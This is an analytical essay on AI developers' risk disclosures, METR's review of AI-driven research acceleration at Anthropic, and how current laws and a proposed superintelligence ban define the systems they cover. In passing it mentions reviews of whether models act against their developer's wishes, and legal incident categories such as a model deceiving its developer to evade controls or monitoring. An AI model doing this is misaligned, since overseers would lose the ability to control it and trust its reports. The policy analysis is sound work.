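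OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, and in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said its own results supported the rating. A company trying to play down its models would be unlikely to choose its most severe label. The rating has some value as advertising because it signals to buyers that the model is powerful. That could give OpenAI a reason to exaggerate, but the institute's tests suggest that it did not.

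### Anthropic's risk reports

Unlike cyber ratings, which measure a danger, Anthropic's threshold for research speed bears directly on a goal. AI that speeds up AI research is a step towards recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic has openly told investors it wants to take that step. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's October 2026 prospectus as making this the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

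METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done most of the outside checks on Anthropic's claims about research speed. METR takes no payment from the companies it examines, though they give it free use of their models.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. From the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

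The miscount favoured Anthropic, but a single wrong entry looks more like carelessness than strategy, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. More seriously, Anthropic had argued about full automation but overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before then. METR also noted in its updated review that the report depended substantially on evidence Anthropic had not made public.

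By July, there was already some public evidence of such a speed-up. Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, though he noted that others at METR disagreed (Kwa, 2026). His estimate also describes individual researchers, whose output can double without the company's models improving twice as fast, because experiments still have to wait for computers.

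Anthropic published its next risk report in August. It told readers that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported, but that research had not yet doubled in speed. There was also a private version, which METR read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two:

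| Source | The speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, public version | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic, private version | Central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR, from figures in the private version | 1.97 on one leading indicator |

Anthropic's public statement was accurate on that indicator, since a speed-up of 1.97 is below 2. But it would have been equally accurate at 1.2, so readers could not tell that the company was within 2% of its own cutoff. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated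 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

This is the clearest documented case of a developer telling the public less than it believed. Anthropic's staff thought they might be past the factor of 2, but the public version didn't mention this possibility. In Anthropic's favour, the published sentence did match its best estimate.

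### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's own measurement came three months later. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

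On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the finding covers only "well-specified" tasks, which software or a language model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous.

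The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR dated internal models from the day most employees could use them, so that models the company never released could sit on the same timeline as the rest. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8:

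- 12 months × 1.9 ≈ 23 months of progress at the earlier rate

That is just short of two years, and the interval extends well to both sides of Anthropic's threshold.

The interval also leaves out much of the uncertainty, because it reflects only how precisely METR knows each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the benchmarks understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

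The philosopher Toby Ord also reached 1.4, but by a different argument. He argued that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that without this jump the scores rise more slowly. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic did not redact. Shlegeris may well be right, but outsiders can't weigh the redacted evidence, so Ord's objection still limits what they can conclude from the scores.

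Anthropic's employees described much larger gains. In informal Slack emoji polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October.

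That 80% makes a difference to whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because Rodriguez describes the threshold as a speed-up caused by AI. METR's central figures give:

- Total speed-up: 2.0 times the old rate, an increase of 1.0
- AI's share of the increase: 80% × 1.0 = 0.8
- Speed-up from AI alone: 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 times the old rate

Anthropic would therefore have reached 2 in October if every cause counts, but not if only AI counts. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had crossed the threshold. thezvi quotes Cotra in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and says the result was no surprise. The estimates are rough enough that people can disagree in good faith about the same data.

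METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still list the kinds of evidence removed, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, but it wrote that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

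Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could amount to "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic's behaviour in other reviews gives his explanation some support. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether Anthropic's models might act against the company's wishes. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing from it, though the review was light and contained fewer secrets. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of similar risks. According to METR's *Frontier Risk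 Report (February to March 2026)*, they withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from noted exceptions. Anthropic seems to redact most where the information could help a rival move faster. A company hiding its position relative to a threshold would remove the same material, but it would presumably have fought harder over the main finding, which METR published freely.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion, and that decision is harder to explain. Anthropic had already published an estimate, which it called conservative, that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An outside check of that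 estimate would have been valuable.

METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised Anthropic's redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

### Crossing the threshold in a securities filing

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met its threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed in current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold covers expected speed-ups as well as observed ones.

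The wording let Anthropic accept the threshold without conceding METR's point about the models of mid-July, but it was also easy to misread. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, said only that the company might reach it soon. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications but not what it would do next. Announcing that a threshold applies therefore does not guarantee that the safeguards are ready.

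In the same filing, Anthropic admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again. Such a failure would be an innocent explanation for the August report. But companies put many broad warnings in such filings to protect themselves, so the admission is only moderate evidence for that explanation.

### Amodei's calls to slow down

In an essay of 12 September, while METR was still collecting data, Dario Amodei urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Anthropic meanwhile finished training three models that it had not released, the last of them in September or October.

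Most of the acceleration that METR measured had already happened when Amodei wrote, so the essay could not have prevented it. He was also asking the whole industry to slow down. In thezvi's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if its competitors did too.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had, on its own, delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5–7% of the 42 days. One likely reason is that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and researchers can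 use what they learn once the large run begins.

The forecast depends on the group's assumptions, and six weeks may be useful for security work regardless of the effect on pace. But if the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic will keep advancing at nearly the speed its chief executive considers dangerous. Critics can fairly call that a gap between words and conduct. It differs from the gap Tegmark described because Amodei is telling the public that AI is improving alarmingly fast, and METR's figures are consistent with that.

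### Why an understated report does not prove intent

Anthropic invited METR in, showed it the private version of the August report and let it publish its finding that the public version fell short. McCandlish said the process began earlier in the year because the company expected progress to keep accelerating. In September Anthropic also published its own estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of such reports, even the August report contained alarming facts that the company did not have to reveal.

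Anthropic had some incentive to be open about fast progress. METR's assessment appeared two weeks before the company's shares began trading, and investors may welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before. But that incentive also makes it harder to see why Anthropic would deliberately understate its progress in August.

People with no stake in Anthropic also underestimated the acceleration. METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, according to thezvi, and changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times as more information came in. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies these risks, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the change was due to AI. If a risk report describes July's models with evidence from before July, its estimates will tend to be too low when progress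 is speeding up, even if everyone who worked on it was honest.

That does not fully explain the public sentence in August, because the private version shows that Anthropic's staff had already considered a factor above 2 plausible, and someone chose to leave that out. The report is 186 pages long, so saving space is an unlikely reason. Protecting an internal estimate from rivals is a more plausible one, and it matches the reason McCandlish gave for the later redactions. Anthropic might also have wanted to delay the security and monitoring work that its policy requires at the threshold, or attention from regulators. Drafts of the passage, with the editors' comments, could show which reason applied.

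## Whether talk of AGI invites regulation or deflects it

A company has a reason to soften its words or its risk reports only if it thinks frank ones would attract regulation. Tegmark assumes they would, but other critics of the industry think companies exaggerate how close and how powerful AGI is, because such talk raises money and keeps lawmakers focused on the future instead of the harm AI does now.

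### The exaggeration theory

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2025 that companies promise AGI is just around the corner so that investors will keep paying for more data and computing power. Only a few companies control those resources, so in its view the promise protects the dominant ones. It says the promise also gives governments an excuse "to sit on their hands". Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate costs of AI because he thought people would not coordinate to solve climate change anyway. On this reasoning, AGI is the best hope of solving it, which justifies more data centres.

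The institute thinks warnings about human extinction also help the industry, whatever the speaker intends, because they make flawed systems look all-powerful. In its view, this encourages people to adopt the systems and politicians to treat AI as an arms race with China.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes the industry's warnings about existential risk as deliberate. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at a New York hotel and decided to hold off regulation by asking for more research, a tactic that other industries copied. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk up future catastrophes, which makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and makes the developers seem to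 be the only people who can control their creations.

The main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and seconds later praised American companies' voluntary rules. A few months after that, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

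Other evidence fits this account less well. Kayser-Bril suspects that the March 2023 letter calling for a pause on the largest models was a diversion, but it came from Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which had good reason to want a pause. OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels was also closer to the tobacco industry's approach, since the company assured officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system. And the AI Act eventually imposed duties on general-purpose models.

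*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain why investors don't lose patience. "Deep hype" means promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future date, which nobody can check yet. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but no single product can disprove a promise of AGI. Venture capitalists invest in technologies that don't exist yet, so they encourage founders to overpromise, and their money then makes the promise look more credible.

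Companies can also vary their predictions of when AGI will arrive. If they say it is near, they can ask for urgent investment and light regulation, and if they say it is distant, nobody can hold them to a deadline. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that this flexibility pushes aside concerns about biased algorithms, environmental damage and lost jobs.

The paper is theoretical and relies on selected statements, so it can't show how large the effect is. It also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible. The AI Now Institute similarly cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and it dismissed FrontierMath as a narrow test. GPT-6 Astra has since nearly mastered the hardest tier of that test. That doesn't make it AGI, but it makes the companies' forecasts look much more plausible than they did in 2025. The claim about diversion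 could still be right, because even accurate forecasts can distract lawmakers.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, made a related criticism of OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper on superintelligence. The paper's ideas, such as public wealth funds and shorter working weeks, would require fundamental changes to society, and Leicht wrote that they would not just "emerge as an organic alternative". On that reading, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", as Goldman reported, because OpenAI would appear open to sweeping change while nobody passed binding rules. Leicht wanted the AI industry to put its political money and lobbying skills behind such an agenda instead.

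Leicht had some grounds for suspicion. Greg Brockman has been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbied against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Nathan Calvin pointed this out, but he also called the paper a real improvement on earlier ones and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, agreed with many of the ideas but had heard them all at Senate forums in 2023 and 2024. She thought the paper lacked ways to carry them out. Leicht's charge would be much stronger with evidence that OpenAI privately lobbied against measures the paper supports.

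### What each theory predicts

Tegmark and the exaggeration theorists agree about what investors hear. They disagree about lawmakers.

| | Tegmark's theory | Exaggeration theory |
|---|---|---|
| What investors hear | AGI is near | AGI is near |
| What lawmakers hear | As little about AGI as possible | AGI is near, and perhaps dangerous |
| How lawmakers react to talk of AGI | They want to regulate the companies | They neglect present harms and trust the companies |
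| What would count against it | Companies volunteer their AGI plans to lawmakers | Companies avoid the subject, or their warnings lead to binding rules |

Both theories can be true of a company at the same time only if it tells different audiences different things, because it can't gain by both hiding AGI from a lawmaker and impressing the same lawmaker with it. It might promise AGI to investors and play it down to lawmakers, or speak boldly to friendly lawmakers and cautiously to those drafting bills. If it plays AGI down to all lawmakers, only the fundraising part of the exaggeration theory can still apply, because talk of AGI can't distract lawmakers who don't hear it.

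### What investors, the public and lawmakers heard

In the first months of 2025, OpenAI told investors, officials and the public that it was pursuing AGI. Altman's January essay, the March letter to the White House and his Senate testimony in May all discussed AGI openly. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, the company raised up to $40 billion in April, in a round led by the investment group SoftBank, with the explicit aim of funding AGI research. OpenAI's private pitches to investors may have differed from the public record.

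Altman was less consistent about what AGI would do. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts Altman's remark that after AGI "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way" with his assurances to investors that returns will follow. The two are compatible, since a product can earn a fortune without changing daily life much. The remark is harder to reconcile with the much bolder claims in his Senate testimony. Tegmark's theory predicts the opposite, that he would make the more modest claims to senators.

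Anthropic has also told all three audiences much the same thing. But its submission to the White House and its prospectus for investors are 19 months apart, so comparing them is a weaker test of consistency than comparing statements made in the same few weeks.

A White House meeting on 29 September 2026, the day Trump made "super intelligence" the government's term for AI, better supports the exaggeration theory. Six executives, including Amodei, Zuckerberg and Brockman, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". They promised internal safety controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable, though it leaves open the possibility of making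 the promises law.

The accord's grand word and voluntary promises fit the exaggeration theory. But Trump chose the word, and it appears only in the accord's title, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Amodei and Altman had also been asking for government rules. The episode still shows that officials can adopt the most ambitious term available without regulating anything.

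Many people don't notice even when companies state their goals openly. In a poll by the research firm Public First, 44% of Americans said they had been unaware that leading AI labs were trying to create superintelligence, and only 23% thought trying was a good idea. Public unawareness of these goals is therefore not enough to show that companies are hiding them.

### Do warnings about the future distract people?

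Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested part of the exaggeration theory in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing would not differ between groups. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those were and how much they would matter.

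The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* (first) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* (first) | +0.12 |
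| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Distraction should also have lowered their ratings of immediate harms. The only sign of this was the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (P = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The article's title is a little too firm, because the experiments found no consistent distraction but did not prove that there is none.

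The experiments also don't test whether talk of AGI distracts institutions. A reader can worry about both bias and extinction, but a committee that spends its hearing on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, makes the similar point that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

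It isn't clear that warnings caused the investment boom either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT drew in investors and the boom then made people more worried about existential risk. But it concedes that executives who oppose regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from current harms.

Hoes and Gilardi's article does not show whether warnings make people want regulation. They asked about a petition for responsible AI in the first experiment and about AI policies in the second, but the article reports no results for either. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulating it. That fits Tegmark's assumption, but it is only a correlation, and people who favour regulation in general may be quicker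 to see risks.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the danger from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% at a Harvard event about existential risk. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But people who attend such a talk are unusually interested in the subject, and a before-and-after survey can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of being asked twice.

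Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who test campaign messages, argue that talk of extinction has not produced sustained public pressure, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, a company trying to avoid regulation should worry more about its forecasts of job losses than about the word "AGI".

Messages about present harms and future catastrophe may also work together. Engagious, a consultancy, tested messages on focus groups of liberals and conservatives in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the most persuasive case for safety rules began with present problems, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in and ended with future catastrophe. Small focus groups can't show which part persuaded people, but the order suggests that campaigners can use present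 harms to make future ones easier to believe.

### Does the name itself matter?

All of these studies varied or measured what people believed about AI's dangers, whereas renaming changes only the label. The closest experiment on labels is in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021), which studied software that makes decisions or helps people make them.

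In their first study, 397 people, mostly in Britain, each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" or "robot", and rated whatever it brought to mind. The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, 14% in how controllable and 11% in how complex. People thought "artificial intelligence" was harder to control than a "computer program" and more like a human. But the term did not significantly affect how well they thought the system would do 13 tasks compared with a person.

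In the second study, 622 people read about a system that assigned maintenance work to a factory employee or judged a call-centre worker's performance. The text differed only in what it called the decision-maker, which was one of six technical terms or "a manager". Overall, people found the decision fairer and trusted it more when an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" made it than when "artificial intelligence" did. The terms did not affect answers to a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just. Among the technical terms, "sophisticated statistical model" had the best ratings for judging performance but the worst for assigning work.

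Langer and colleagues conclude that people can choose terms strategically to influence how others see a system. Their results make it plausible that a milder name could make AI seem easier to control. But they did not ask about regulation, and their participants judged workplace software rather than a company's plan to build AI smarter than people.

An earlier American survey also randomly assigned respondents the term "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". GovAI's *Appendix C* shows that it measured which applications people associated with each term, so it does not test whether talk of AGI invites or deflects regulation either.

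No published experiment appears to have compared how "AGI", "superintelligence" and a milder phrase affect support for regulation, so the claim that renaming the goal reduces demand for regulation appears to be untested. Polls don't settle the question. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked American adults about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and found that nearly three-quarters wanted advanced AI to develop slowly and under heavy regulation. This suggests that support for regulation doesn't depend on the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence", but the institute campaigns for such regulation and did not compare its wording with any other.

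A proper test would describe the same company plan to everyone and change only the name of the goal. It would then ask about specific rules, such as tests before release. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, a tenth of a standard deviation, each version would need about 1,600 readers:

- 16 ÷ 0.1² = 1,600 per version
- 3 versions × 1,600 = 4,800 readers

That is the size of Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, so the test is affordable. The test should also include versions without any description, because people take the terms to mean different things. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023 American adults typically expected AGI in two years and superintelligence in five, although the survey defined neither. If "superintelligence" raised support for regulation only when it came without a description, people would be reacting to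 what they imagined the company was building.

### Lawmakers who cite the companies' warnings

Some lawmakers have used the industry's warnings as an argument for regulation. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the companies building the most advanced AI had themselves warned that it might outpace existing safeguards. He complained that the administration had responded by renaming the technology and letting the companies police themselves, according to NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」！民調僅25%挺他 法律效力也成謎*.

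A week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed banning artificial superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, but talk of superintelligence clearly did not distract its sponsors from regulation.

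Von der Leyen repeated a similar warning and then praised voluntary rules. Politicians have therefore cited the industry's warnings to argue for binding limits, but also while praising self-regulation. These examples can't show which response is more common.

Measuring the average effect would require knowing what the same lawmakers would have done without the warnings. Sanders had told AI companies to stop building uncontrollable machines a month before he introduced the bill, and in June he had proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. He might have wanted a ban even if AI executives had never mentioned danger. The Hugging Face break-in and the approaching midterm elections also gave lawmakers reasons to act.

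Journalists are also much more likely to notice a senator who quotes Altman in support of a bill than one who hears the same warning and decides to leave safety to the experts at OpenAI. If warnings persuaded 20 members of Congress to support limits and 30 others to trust the companies, news reports about the 20 would suggest that warnings invite regulation, even though the warnings had deflected it on balance.

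Researchers could get a better estimate by sending otherwise identical briefings to randomly chosen legislative offices, with the companies' warnings in only half of them. They could then compare how many offices in each group supported a specific rule.

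## Whether a new name can take a company outside the law

A softer name might make lawmakers less eager to write new rules, but it could free a company from existing rules only if those rules applied to "AGI" or "superintelligence" by name. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act instead single out the most advanced models largely by the computing power used to train them. A claim that a company changed its wording to avoid regulation must therefore be about future laws or the way officials enforce the present ones.

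### What brings a developer under the current laws

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which the law defines as foundation models trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) describes a foundation model as a general-purpose model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has started such a training run. The law can therefore apply before there is a product to name.

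Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which the law calls "large frontier developers", must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them for each violation. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a company's compliance with its framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

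"Catastrophic risk" covers only single incidents that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model would also have to contribute by helping to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

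Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". O’Melveny lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

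The July 2026 Hugging Face incident fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, The Next Web reported.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The version the legislature passed defined large developers by how much they spent on computing power. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue. New York is stricter in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI backed it, along with a similar law in Illinois, according to The Next Web.

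The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating AGI as such, because it requires providers of "general-purpose AI models" to document those models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act defines them as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". That wording leaves a company little room to argue that a new name puts its model outside the Act.

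Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It may argue that its model is an exception, but must support this with evidence about the model. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

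The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to its ability. If researchers found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the calculations, that model could fall outside the American laws whatever its developer called it. California therefore requires its Department of Technology to review each year whether the definitions need updating.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

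Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's bill would ban superintelligence by name. A court would still apply the bill's definition of the word, which the sponsors have described in more than one way.

Some of the confusion comes from the dates. On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders' Senate office announced "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* and linked to a summary. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text had not yet come out, but MeriTalk (2026) reported that Sanders had introduced the bill that day. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that he and Casar unveiled it on 23 September. The bill is now S. 5493.

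The definition appears to have narrowed between those dates. The table compares Sanders and Casar's September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with the press release of 23 September, which is preserved in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| | Early summary | Press release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people, the system must | "match or exceed" them | "exceed" them |
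| Across | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level | Included | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The bill's own wording would decide a case. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. That description is close to the press release.

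An example shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose mental work consisted of 100 equally important tasks, and an AI system equalled people at 60, beat them at 20 and did worse at the other 20.

- Early summary: 60 + 20 = 80 tasks at which it matches or exceeds people, so the ban would very likely apply.
- Press release: 20 tasks at which it exceeds people, well short of most, so the first test would not apply.

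By most definitions this system would be AGI, so the summary described a ban on AGI but called it a ban on superintelligence. Neither wording specifies whether the system is compared with an average person, a trained professional or the best person in the field. In many cases that choice could determine whether a system is covered, just as it affects what counts as AGI in the wider dispute over the term.

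The summary's phrase about easy modification might also have covered current models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored far higher on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games when it could use OpenAI's features. A regulator could have treated the use of those features as an easy modification and judged Astra by the higher score. But puzzle games are only one domain, and Astra's results on long office workflows were much weaker.

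The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six warning signs, and this part may affect developers sooner. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first on the bill's list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction, Roll Call reports.

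Reason argues that this would outlaw AI already in use, because the sponsors' press release described current models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". The objection is serious, although a court would rely on the statute rather than a press release, and it might decide that automating "the process" means automating all of it. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, which is well short of all of it. But "greatly accelerate" is a lower standard, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which could well meet it.

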